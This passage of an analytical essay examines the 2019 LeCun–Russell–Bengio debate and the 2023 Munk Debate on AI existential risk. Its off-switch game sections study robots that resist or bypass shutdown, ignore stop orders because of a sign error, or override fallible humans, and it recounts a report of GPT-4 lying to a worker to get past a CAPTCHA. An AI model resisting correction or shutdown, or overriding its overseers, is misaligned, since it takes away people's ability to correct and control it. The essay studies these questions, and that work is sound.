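LeCun argued that fixing bad objectives is nothing new. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws deter theft by punishing it. Societies even correct corporations and governments, which he called super-human and super-intelligent entities. He admitted that this occasionally fails, and added that such failures were a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI. This weakens the precedent, because he cited corporations and governments as evidence that people can control something more capable than themselves, yet also considered them a threat to our existence.

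LeCun had written that existential threats have to be designed as such, and Russell asked whether anybody had designed climate change. He said people had created the corporation to maximize a fixed objective, profit, without meaning to endanger humanity. In his account, fossil-fuel companies foresaw global warming five decades ago and planned a campaign that outwitted everybody else, so that they won in the real world despite losing the academic argument. Russell had just come from a scientific meeting on climate control, where participants thought it too dangerous to develop ways of reflecting sunlight away from the Earth because they feared that fossil-fuel companies would use the mere existence of this remedy as leverage to keep burning carbon. A safeguard held in reserve can thus make people less willing to fix the original problem, which is a difficulty for any list of escalating remedies.

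LeCun did not answer the climate example. He could have replied that the people running these companies knew what they were doing, so the harm did not come from a machine blindly following a badly written objective. He did say that Russell's problems had nothing to do with AI as such, and belonged to law, economics, politics and ethics. That may be true, but the example still counts against him because it suggests that correction can come too late even for pollution, which is fairly easy to measure and which governments know how to tax. Russell noted that such correction works unless the offender is too powerful.

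Other harms are harder to price. Russell saw damage that a machine's objective leaves out as an externality, the economists' term for damage that a company does to others and does not pay for. Nobody has a good way to assess the cost of software that gradually changes what its users want or believe. He therefore advised against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in products that deal with people. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, and he wrote that a system with a fixed objective will learn to manipulate people to get that reward.

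### Rewriting the objective of a clever machine

In response to the comparison with companies, LeCun pointed out that people can rewrite a machine's objective more directly than a company's. He also wanted part of an autonomous system's objective to be trainable, so that its handlers could teach it to behave properly without reprogramming it. Bengio agreed that people have much more control over machines than over each other, and he hoped that machines that learn values would handle unforeseen situations better than a legal code does. But he thought no one could rule out a future AI clever enough to foil attempts to give it a harmless objective.

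LeCun replied that if engineers can build such a system, they can build an equally powerful one to set its objective. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network, the generator, produces pictures of things such as faces, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator improves by learning to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real.

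Bengio, who had supervised the invention of this technique, warned that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased. His first example was actor-critic learning, in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. He said engineers use the critic's estimate only as a baseline, not as the objective. They compare it with the reward that arrives, which makes the training signal less noisy. In his second example, engineers stop training the discriminator but let the generator keep optimizing against it. The generator then settles on one kind of output that the discriminator rates highly, unless the engineers also reward variety.

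LeCun did not respond to this point. He could have replied that the discriminator normally keeps learning, so the generator cannot exploit the same mistake for long, but that defence depends on having correct examples to learn from. The discriminator learns from real photographs, and the critic from real rewards. A learned judge of good conduct would need correct verdicts, including verdicts on plans that people find hard to assess, which are the cases LeCun wanted the second machine to handle. Bengio concluded that the problem needed much more research, and said that research challenges did not frighten him.

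### Machines that police machines

LeCun claimed that a machine designed only to neutralize a rogue superintelligence "will win every time", because specialized machines always beat general ones. *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, a second copy of the thread, includes an earlier exchange in which he said, more cautiously, that such a machine would almost certainly succeed. He compared it to a virus, which can kill a human despite being far less intelligent.

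Nobody tested this claim, and it needs more support than LeCun gave it. He assumed similar computing resources, but a rogue machine might run on the best computers its owner has, and the defender must find the machine before fighting it. Defence is also a broader task than chess, because if the rogue machine can use any means, the defender has to anticipate all of them. LeCun's virus example is awkward for him too, because a virus can kill people without being intelligent.

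Russell called the idea frightening and suspected that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio understood Russell to mean that the defensive robots would carry weapons and that their objectives could be misaligned too. LeCun answered that he meant something closer to police than to an army, with jurisdiction over AI systems but not over humans. But that limit is part of the defensive robots' objective, and designers can get it wrong like any other part.

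When a reader asked what use superintelligence would be in a fistfight, LeCun replied with an argument from physics. He said that heat limits how much computing power fits in a given space, and that energy and the speed of light limit communication, so a smarter machine must be larger and use more power, which makes it easier to attack. These limits are real, but he gave no figures to suggest that they lie near human ability. Physical attack also requires somebody willing to carry it out. Facebook's computers were not hidden, yet Russell had said that the public could not switch it off.

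### What the thread settled

During the dispute, Bengio wrote that he thought the main disagreement was whether people could handle misaligned objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell would not. Zador agreed with much of this summary, including that value alignment was an unsolved problem. He expected AI to have large unintended effects, just as books had weakened people's memories and social media had disrupted politics, but he considered killer robots a distraction from more serious issues.

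Near the end, LeCun proposed four points he thought they might agree on. Three restated his case for correcting objectives: nobody can predict every consequence of an objective, so it must be modifiable, and people must modify it whenever bad effects emerge. The fourth was that people should have an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as adults educate children, instead of by programming. He thought they might still disagree about the risk that somebody would inadvertently build a system powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence, with a bad and "(somehow)" unmodifiable objective.

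Nobody objected to the four points, and that agreement is meaningful. Both sides consider a machine whose objective nobody can change unacceptable. But the word in brackets leaves out Bostrom's point that an agent has a reason to keep its present goals. This is one way an objective could become unmodifiable without anyone intending it.

Bengio replied in the thread that when only weak humans had bad aims, the damage was always limited and local. As people build more powerful tools and organizations, he argued, smarter agents can more easily exploit the gap between their objective and the common good, and each gap does more damage. Society then has little time or warning to react.

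If a bad objective does damage at a rate r, and people need time t to notice the fault, agree on a remedy and install it, the total damage is r × t. The ability to rewrite machines, which LeCun pointed to, shortens the installation. At Facebook, installing a remedy was probably quicker than recognizing that clicks were the wrong thing to count. Bengio argues that r grows with the power of the system and that t may grow too, if a clever system makes the fault harder to notice. LeCun did not reply, so the thread left open whether correction would come in time.

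### A machine that does not know its objective

Russell wanted to remove the machine's reason to resist correction, so that people would not have to correct it before it could stop them. In the thread, he proposed that people stop building machines around a fixed, known objective. Bengio said he liked this approach, but LeCun did not comment on it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) compares the standard model of fixed objectives to the story of the genie who grants three wishes, where the third wish is always to undo the first two. He suggests building machines that are uncertain about what people want.

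Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, had already worked out a simple version, with Russell as a co-author. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows U. The robot has three options:

- It can act without asking, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
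- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the robot believes the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, which makes it the best option by the robot's own standard.

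Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options, and prove that with a rational human

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) }.

The first quantity is the gain from waiting rather than switching off, and the second is the gain from waiting rather than acting. In the example they are 6 and 8, so Δ is 6. Neither can be negative, and both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Such a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone even if it is fairly confident that the action is good.

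The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information about whether its action is bad. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but it is no more likely to strike when the action is bad, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent cannot learn anything more about its reward, so it can replace the uncertain reward with its average and behave exactly as if it were certain. Uncertainty alone would therefore not have made the coffee robot allow itself to be switched off.

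### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button. If the human in the example makes the wrong decision with probability e, the robot's expected payoff from waiting is 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e, or 6 − 14e. This falls to zero when e is about 0.43, and above that the robot does better to switch itself off, which is harmless. The result is less reassuring when the robot starts out believing that the action is probably good.

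*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells Russell's example of a robot, Rob, that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of the booking's value to her is spread evenly between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. In a second version, Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, so booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. If Alice makes mistakes at rate e, asking is worth 18 − 26e in the first version and 40.5 − 41e in the second.

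| Case | Act without asking | Ask a perfect human | Error rate at which asking stops paying | What the robot then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −20 | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| Hotel, Rob unsure | 10 | 18 | 31% | Books without asking |
| Hotel, Rob confident | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% | Books without asking |

A confident robot will therefore override a human who is right almost 99 percent of the time. A robot that is certain of an action's value will override any human who sometimes errs. If it knows that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by asking a perfect human, which also yields 10, while asking a human who errs 5 percent of the time yields only 9.5.

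Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how quickly that chance rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits if its uncertainty is large enough, and the human's choices track U well enough, to outweigh the losses from mistaken overrulings. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

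In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers cannot simply make it as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. A robot maker would therefore have a commercial reason to make its robots more confident. Mallah had the same worry about safeguards in general.

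Uncertainty might also help with LeCun's police machines. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) models a defending agent that faces an adversary and can ask a human what to do. If the human is rational, any uncertainty about the relevant payoffs gives the defender a reason to ask. This partly answers Bengio's objection to armed defenders, although a defender that stops to ask may lose to an attacker that doesn't.

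### When the human knows less, or the job goes on

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), with Russell again a co-author, drops this assumption. In its example, a robot has some code for deleting files on a human's computer. The human knows whether the operating system is old or new, the robot knows which version the code is for, and all four combinations are equally likely.

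| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human's best strategy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the robot runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff is 1.75. Under the best policy, the robot therefore bypasses its off switch half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

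When a robot acts without asking, the human benefits as long as the robot's information and objective are correct, but the human cannot check either. Two obvious remedies are to give the human more information and to let the robot communicate a little more, but Garber and colleagues show that either can make the robot defer less. Their result matters for the 2019 dispute because a very capable machine would probably know a great deal that its handlers did not.

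The original game also lasts for only one decision. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, consider a robot that will play 100 rounds and has two possible actions. If the human rejects the first action and tells it to shut down, the robot does better to stay on, do nothing briefly, then ask about the second action. Letting the human also say "wait" fixes this, because an order to shut down then means that no other action is worth trying, and the robot obeys. Freedman and Gleave note that their disobedient robots mostly pause or ask for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected. That is a much milder failure than the coffee robot's, and it would leave people more time.

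### When the machine is sure of the wrong thing

Carey (2017) raised a more serious objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the study of machines that work out what people want by observing them.) The proof that the robot will respect an off switch assumes that its beliefs about human preferences are sound, but people want the switch in case the designers have made a mistake.

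In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. The robot is correctly unsure which. But a programmer has a 10 percent chance of having made a sign error that makes the robot count the −50 as +54. A robot with this error expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever the human wants, so an order to stop gives it no reason to change its choice, and it ignores the order. The error and the dangerous preference coincide 5 percent of the time, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5, more than all the good the robot can do.

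An off switch that the robot is free to ignore does not change this result. If the programmers hard-wire the robot to obey the switch, the human can secure an average of 0.9, but only if the robot cannot avoid situations in which the switch works. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even the sound robot shut down at once. A reward just large enough to make the robot indifferent fails if it can gain anything by getting around the switch.

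Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed wrong models as a subject for future work, and Carey took up the problem. One proposed repair was to have the robot obey for a trial period, check how well it predicts the human's orders, and go on obeying if it predicts them badly. Carey found a case where this also fails, because the robot mistakes two different actions for the same one and so its predictions appear perfect. He recommended a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the program was faulty. He did not give up on Russell's approach, and thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within it.

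Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the related objection that a robot that defers because it still has something to learn will stop deferring once it has learned it. It might also refuse to shut down, learn what it needs another way, and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had mentioned this possibility themselves. If the robot has a slightly wrong idea of how behaviour reveals preferences, it will become certain of a slightly wrong objective, and nobody will be able to correct it.

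*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes Russell's reply. He argued that the machine would begin with very broad beliefs and narrow them only gradually, and that it would let people switch it off for the reasons given in the original proof. He also thought that a method for learning human values was real progress, just as a correct procedure for finding square roots is better than a guess. Yudkowsky granted that this was progress towards a machine with the right goals, but not towards one that people can shut down. Russell's reply works for a machine that still has a lot to learn from people, but not for Carey's robot, whose beliefs exclude the truth from the start. People would therefore have to find such errors while the machine was still uncertain enough to accept correction.

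Yudkowsky objected that nobody knows how to train uncertainty about human preferences into today's neural networks. Russell answered that this was a problem for deep learning rather than for AI as a whole, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program. In *If We Succeed* he had predicted that the field would turn back towards such systems within a decade. The leading companies still build on LLMs, and Russell's remedy, like LeCun's, depends on a design they have not adopted.

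## The Munk Debate and the social-media arguments of 2023

On 22 June 2023 LeCun and Bengio debated each other at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, as part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates. Bengio, who had been a mediator in the 2019 thread, joined Tegmark in arguing for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Each speaker had six minutes to open and three to reply. Rudyard Griffiths then chaired about forty minutes of open discussion, which was followed by closing statements.

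Griffiths also interviewed the four speakers separately before the debate. The Hub, a Canadian news site, published the transcripts, which are the best record of the speakers' own words. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* is a machine-made summary of the recording of the debate itself. It follows the argument but often doesn't name the speaker, so it is unreliable for anyone's exact wording.

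### What each speaker argued

Tegmark opened by arguing that technology, from rocks to nuclear and biological weapons, has become able to do more and more damage, and he expected machines that surpass people at everything to continue the trend. In his interview he described three ways this could end humanity. A machine could pursue a goal that doesn't match ours and destroy us as a by-product, much as people have wiped out species by clearing rainforest for money. Somebody who wants to kill everyone could order an obedient machine to do it. Or people could be outcompeted. Companies run by AI would beat companies run by humans, the same would happen to armies and then governments, and eventually nobody would need humans for anything.

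The podcast MLST, in *Munk Debate on AI commentary David Foster*, complained that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism for all this damage. That is a fair criticism of the argument from the trend in weapons, because their growing power does not explain how AI would become one. But the competition scenario does have a mechanism. The other side replied that adopting AI does not guarantee better results, and that people kept their abilities after the arrival of writing and calculators. Tegmark's side answered that people moved from muscle work to brain work when machines became stronger than they were, and would have nowhere to move once machines were better at both. This answers the point about calculators, which do only part of a job, but not Mitchell's position that no machine will replace people across the board any time soon. The last step, from losing control to dying out, still had little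 support. Tegmark told Griffiths only that it was "pretty obvious that that could end badly".

Bengio was more worried about people misusing AI. Once machines smarter than us are easy to obtain, he said, somebody malicious or misguided will almost certainly give them instructions that lead to a catastrophe. LeCun replied, in an argument close to his 2019 claim about defensive machines, that good people will have the better AI because they are more numerous and better funded than bad ones. He pointed to social networks, where AI already takes down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. Mitchell called misuse the only plausible route to disaster, but argued that terrorists can already find instructions for weapons online, and that society's institutions put many obstacles in their way.

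LeCun's example is weaker than it looks, because a filter can succeed by catching 95 percent of hate speech, but stopping 95 percent of engineered plagues would not be enough. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises a different problem in *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes* (2023). Good people can defend themselves with powerful AI only if somebody knows how to make it do what they want, and this was one of the points in dispute.

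Bengio also argued that survival is a useful subgoal for almost any goal, a point he had once asked LeCun to answer. LeCun replied, as he had in 2019, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers would build machines to be submissive. His reply again missed the argument, which does not depend on a desire to dominate.

LeCun argued that AI safety is an ordinary engineering problem, like the safety of jet engines. He said engineers would start with machines about as clever as a mouse and make them cleverer step by step, checking their behaviour at each stage. Tegmark had already argued in his opening statement that repeated correction works for weaker technologies but not for one as powerful as superhuman AI. LeCun told Griffiths that if people found they could not build such machines safely, they would not build them. He recalled that engineers in the 1950s had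 seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets but gave them up because of the danger.

The best reply to LeCun is in Tegmark's interview, though Tegmark did not address it to him. Tegmark said researchers had advised for years against connecting powerful systems to the internet, teaching them to write code, or teaching them to manipulate people, and that companies under commercial pressure had done all three. The end of the nuclear car projects is an encouraging precedent, but nobody was earning billions from nuclear cars at the time.

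LeCun conceded in the same interview that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe" and that if merely enlarging them led to human-level intelligence, the result would be unsafe too. He did not believe it would, and bet that LLMs of the current kind would disappear within five years, by June 2028, because more controllable designs would replace them. His confidence in 2023 therefore depended as much on a forecast about architecture as on any argument about safety. Neither opponent appears to have asked him what he would advise if he lost the bet.

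Mitchell disagreed with LeCun, her debate partner, almost as much as with the other side. He expected superhuman machines and thought people would control them, while she considered such machines too remote to take seriously. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a retrospective, regrets that the motion's opponents did not have a second speaker who would argue in detail that superhuman AI can easily be made safe.

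She argued that AI systems have no desires or agency of their own, and that people attribute minds to them because they use language. She had investigated a *New York Times* story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to block bots. She found that a person had prompted GPT-4 at every step, suggested hiring the worker and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 could not use the web. Her correction was right about GPT-4, but it has little bearing on systems built to act on their own.

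Her most interesting argument concerned what she called the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. She argued that a machine that fixes climate change by killing everyone has misunderstood the request, so it is not smarter than people in every respect. She had already used this argument against Russell in a 2021 podcast. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean by incomplete instructions.

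Tegmark came close to answering Mitchell in Toronto. He said that intelligence is a tool, that a cleverer Hitler would have been worse, and that it is naive to expect cleverer machines to care about us. He needed to add that a machine can understand a wish without sharing it. Byrnes gives the example of intelligent sociopaths, who know what other people consider wrong and are not moved by it. Bengio had left room for Mitchell's objection in his interview, when he spoke of actions that the AI perhaps "doesn't realize is really bad for us". She was right to find a machine with that confusion odd. The coffee robot of 2019 is not confused in this way, since it can know that the human objects and press the button anyway.

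### A possible catastrophe or a probable one?

Griffiths defined "existential" only after the opening statements and rebuttals. He used Bostrom's definition, which covers early extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nobody defined "threat", and the speakers used it in at least two ways.

In his closing statement, Tegmark told the audience that a probability above zero was enough to vote for the motion. LeCun put the risk on a par with that of an asteroid strike and said that nobody can disprove a science-fiction plot. Mitchell's side claimed only that the probability was very low, not that it was zero. That position met Tegmark's standard for supporting the motion, but his opponents did not regard it as a concession.

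His standard is too weak to be useful. Byrnes, who is on his side, points out in a comment that humanity would die out if everybody jumped off a cliff at once, yet no one calls this an existential risk, because it will not happen. But requiring that a catastrophe be probable would be too strict, since astronomers who found a 5 percent chance of a giant meteor could rightly call it a threat. A sensible standard between these would count a danger as a threat if it is likely enough to be worth spending something to prevent. By that standard, the vote depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which got little attention.

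Even the figures that circulated were unreliable. Karl von Wendt, who supported the motion, summarized the speakers' positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) and gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio wrote in to correct him, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop.

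LeCun and Bengio also disagreed about whether a danger still counts as a risk if people will deal with it. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would make the machines safe. Bengio replied that anybody who proposes a solution has admitted there is a problem. Byrnes compares this to asking whether fire threatens a city that has a fire brigade. Two people can agree about how often houses burn and how good the firefighters are, and still answer differently. Similarly, someone could accept all of LeCun's forecasts and still vote for the motion.

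The motion set no date, but much of the debate was about timing. Mitchell limited her denial to the foreseeable future, and told Griffiths that nobody could say what AI would be like in 500 years. Byrnes replied that nobody should be 99 percent sure that a given advance is more than thirty years away, and that thirty years is foreseeable because people plan for climate and pensions over longer periods. He also complained that Bengio came close to conceding on stage that the danger matters only if it is less than twenty years off. In his interview, however, Bengio said he would worry even if superhuman AI were twenty years away, because decades of warning about climate change had produced so little, and that people should start work whether they had three years or thirty.

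An analogy used in the discussion, apparently by Tegmark, placed all the speakers on a boat. Bengio fears a waterfall ahead, Mitchell doubts that there is one, and LeCun expects to work out what to do when the boat gets closer. Only LeCun is arguing that safety work can wait, since Mitchell's position is that there may be no danger to address.

Mitchell's other main point was that talk of extinction distracts from disinformation, bias and other harms AI already causes. Bengio acknowledged the present harms and asked people to prepare for future ones too. Byrnes objected that by Mitchell's reasoning every problem is a distraction from every other. A reader replied that money and attention are limited, so people have to rank problems, and Byrnes agreed. But ranking them requires an estimate of how likely extinction is. Mitchell is right that the topic wastes time if the chance is negligible,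 but wrong if it is 10 percent. Her complaint therefore depends on the answer to the motion and cannot be a reason for voting against it.

### Who has to prove what?

Each side thought the other should supply the evidence. Mitchell wanted assessments of AI to rest on empirical data, and compared the alarm to calls to halt vaccines based on unfounded speculation. She added that predictions of superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s had been wrong. Tegmark asked his opponents for extraordinary evidence that superhuman AI would not be a threat. He also wanted the law to shift the burden of proof to AI companies, so that they would have to persuade a regulator that their products were safe before selling them, as drug companies do.

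Bengio answered the demand for data by pointing to the steady improvement of AI systems, which makes the danger unlike a teapot that someone claims is orbiting in space. Byrnes adds a thought experiment in which telescopes show a fleet of alien ships coming closer each year. Everyone would agree that the fleet might wipe us out, even though nobody would have a tested model for calculating the chance. The example shows that Mitchell's standard of evidence is too strict for events without precedent, but it does not show that advanced AI resembles the fleet, because the ships in the example already exist.

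The burden of proof in a debate is separate from the burden of proof in regulation. Bengio and Tegmark were arguing for the motion, so they had to give reasons for it and could not win by demanding proof of safety. A regulator can reasonably require the seller of a dangerous product to show that the product is safe enough, even if critics have proved nothing. Mitchell could have opposed the motion and still supported Tegmark's drug-style regulator, and she did tell Griffiths that she was optimistic about governments' efforts to regulate AI.

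The comparison with medicines is also limited. Regulators accept some risk after weighing trial results against benefits, but a trial needs a product to test and a failure that leaves survivors. Showing with 95 percent confidence that something fails less than once in a thousand uses takes about 3,000 consecutive uses without a failure, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. Aircraft makers can collect that much experience, but nobody can collect it for the loss of control over a superhuman machine. Both sides therefore have to argue from indirect evidence, which a confident claim of safety needs as much as a confident claim of danger.

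### How small a risk is small enough?

In 2019, Bengio guessed that a 99.9 percent chance of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. His guess is useful for finding out whether the sides disagree about the size of the risk or about how much risk to accept.

If the remaining 0.1 percent is the chance that everyone alive dies, the expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million, which is roughly the number of people tobacco kills in a year. The same calculation with other figures from the dispute gives a very wide range of results.

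| Chance of extinction | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | Tegmark's figure for the asteroid risk to which LeCun compared AI | 80 |
| 1 in a million | Natural asteroid or comet impact within a century, from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Bengio's 2019 remark | 8 million |
| 1 in 10 | The level above which von Wendt placed Tegmark | 800 million |

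The rows cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable. They still show that LeCun and Tegmark disagreed mostly about how likely extinction is, rather than how much risk is acceptable. If AI were as unlikely to kill us as an asteroid, Tegmark would have little to worry about, and LeCun has never said that he would accept a one in ten chance of extinction.

Risk tolerance matters more for the probabilities in the middle of the table. LeCun stressed the benefits of AI, and if it prevented more than 8 million early deaths, someone who counted only expected lives might accept a 0.1 percent risk of extinction. Russell could answer that extinction also prevents every later generation from existing, which this calculation leaves out. A reader of Byrnes's essay raised the opposite worry, that tiny probabilities of enormous losses can be used to justify almost anything. That objection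 is reasonable at one in 100 million but weaker at about one in a thousand, a risk against which people routinely insure their houses.

It is also unclear from Bengio's remark whether the 99.9 percent applies to the whole of history or to each new system. Many people would find it reassuring as a chance for the whole of history. But if it applies to each system and failures are independent, the risk of at least one disaster is 9.5 percent after 100 systems and 63 percent after 1,000.

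### The votes

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 percent against, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The electronic voting system failed at the end, so Griffiths tried a show of hands. He called the result a draw for the time being and promised to email ticket buyers a ballot within 24 hours.

Von Wendt at first reported a final result of 61 to 39. A reader later copied the tallied result, 64 percent for and 36 percent against, from the organisers' page. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against the motion. The series awards victory to the side that gains votes.

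Munk Debates (2023) also announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points was the net shift, and the number of people who changed their minds is unknown. The net shift would be the same if 20 percent had moved from yes to no and 17 percent from no to yes.

The shift could have occurred without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 2,000 people voted at the start, 1,340 for the motion and 660 against. If 50 percent of the supporters and 57 percent of the opponents answered the email, the ballots would be 670 to 376, or 64 percent to 36. The organisers did not say how many people replied. Von Wendt counted raised hands among the people visible behind the stage and found almost a tie, which might point to a larger shift, but those seats were a small and arbitrary part of the hall.

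The votes show that most of a self-selected Toronto audience took the threat seriously in June 2023, and that an evening with two prominent sceptics did little to change this. They cannot show who was right, and they are poor evidence of which arguments worked, because voters had to decide for themselves what "threat" meant, and some may have been voting on Tegmark's call for a pause. Byrnes points out that a person can think AI is a very large danger and still oppose a ban, as he does.

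### Who gains from the warnings?

Before the debate began, Mitchell had told Griffiths that it was "great marketing" for a company to claim that its AI could wipe out the human race. A few weeks earlier, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a statement that AI could cause extinction. Tegmark found their signatures extremely encouraging and took them as a sign that the people in charge were growing wiser. When Griffiths mentioned that companies were asking for regulation, Mitchell replied that they sometimes lobbied against it too.

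The dispute became much sharper in late October 2023, as governments prepared for a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Tegmark wrote on X that LeCun should offer arguments instead of mockery. LeCun answered that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were the ones lobbying and attempting regulatory capture. He accused Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio of giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research, and warned that a few companies would control the technology. Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt.

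Hinton replied on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which didn't fit the theory. Bengio, who had been arguing with LeCun on Facebook that month, defended restrictions on the ground that very powerful systems are too dangerous to release to everyone. He had raised corporate interests himself in Toronto, but as a reason for government to intervene. Fossil-fuel companies had hidden the damage they did to protect their profits, he said, so governments should step in when a company's aims and society's needs diverge.

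Hinton's reply is good evidence that he was not speaking for Google, but it answers only part of the charge, because companies can profit from a warning that somebody else gives sincerely. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983, using American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the laws brought them business. The mechanism LeCun feared is also realistic. A safety test that costs 10 million dollars would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue but would lead a university group to give up. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the largest systems.

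The motives of the people arguing do not affect the argument about risk. The coffee robot argument is equally sound or unsound whether Russell, a lobbyist or a competitor makes it. Motive matters when someone asks to be believed on authority, as both sides sometimes did. Hinton complained on X that LeCun gave great weight to his own opinion and almost none to those of equally qualified experts. If expert opinion is the evidence, it is fair to ask what experts stand to gain, as long as the question is asked of all of them.

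LeCun worked for Meta, which released its Llama 2 model as a free download in July 2023 and would have suffered from limits on open release. He now runs a company whose product is meant to replace LLMs. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies. The institute Tegmark leads and the non-profit Bengio has since founded both depend on donors who take the danger seriously. Mitchell writes popular books sceptical of claims about AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sell the systems they warn about. Hinton had perhaps the least to gain in 2023, so his testimony is more credible, but his estimates may still be inaccurate.

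LeCun was still making the charge three years later. In the post of 22 November 2026 that NDTV printed, he said Amodei had hyped the dangers "since GPT-2", OpenAI's 2019 model, to make open models illegal. He compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning Arabic printing to control religious dogma. NDTV notes that the history is more complicated, since there was Arabic printing in Aleppo by 1706 and the sultan authorized a press in the capital in 1727.

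Amodei's public position is narrower than the one LeCun attributes to him. He told a US Senate hearing in July 2023 that a company cannot monitor or withdraw a model after an uncontrolled release, but that the open models of the time posed fairly limited risks. In July 2026 he said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but argued that more powerful ones could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks.

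The difference may be smaller in practice than it sounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led, found that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Restrictions on open models as capable as today's best closed ones could therefore start to affect developers within about a year, so LeCun has a reason to worry about where Amodei would draw the line. The report also found that users can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models, and that nobody can recall these models after their release. LeCun's post addressed neither problem.

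## Can safety work wait until the design is known?

LeCun has another objection to rules for advanced AI, which has nothing to do with who profits from them: he thinks they come too early. He has said the same about research on controlling very capable machines, and at times about the whole debate. He has never set out this waiting argument in one place, but his statements since 2019 rest on four premises:

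1. Nobody can make a machine safe before somebody has designed it.
2. Nobody has a design for human-level AI, and no present system leads to one.
3. Progress will be gradual, so people will see dangers coming and have time to act.
4. Builders will use that time well, because they have every reason to make safe products.

LeCun believes that nobody can work on the problem yet, but he is calm because he also expects slow progress and careful builders. Someone who shared that belief but expected the last steps to come suddenly should be more frightened than Bengio, because people could do nothing before the design appeared and would have little time afterwards.

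### What LeCun wanted to postpone

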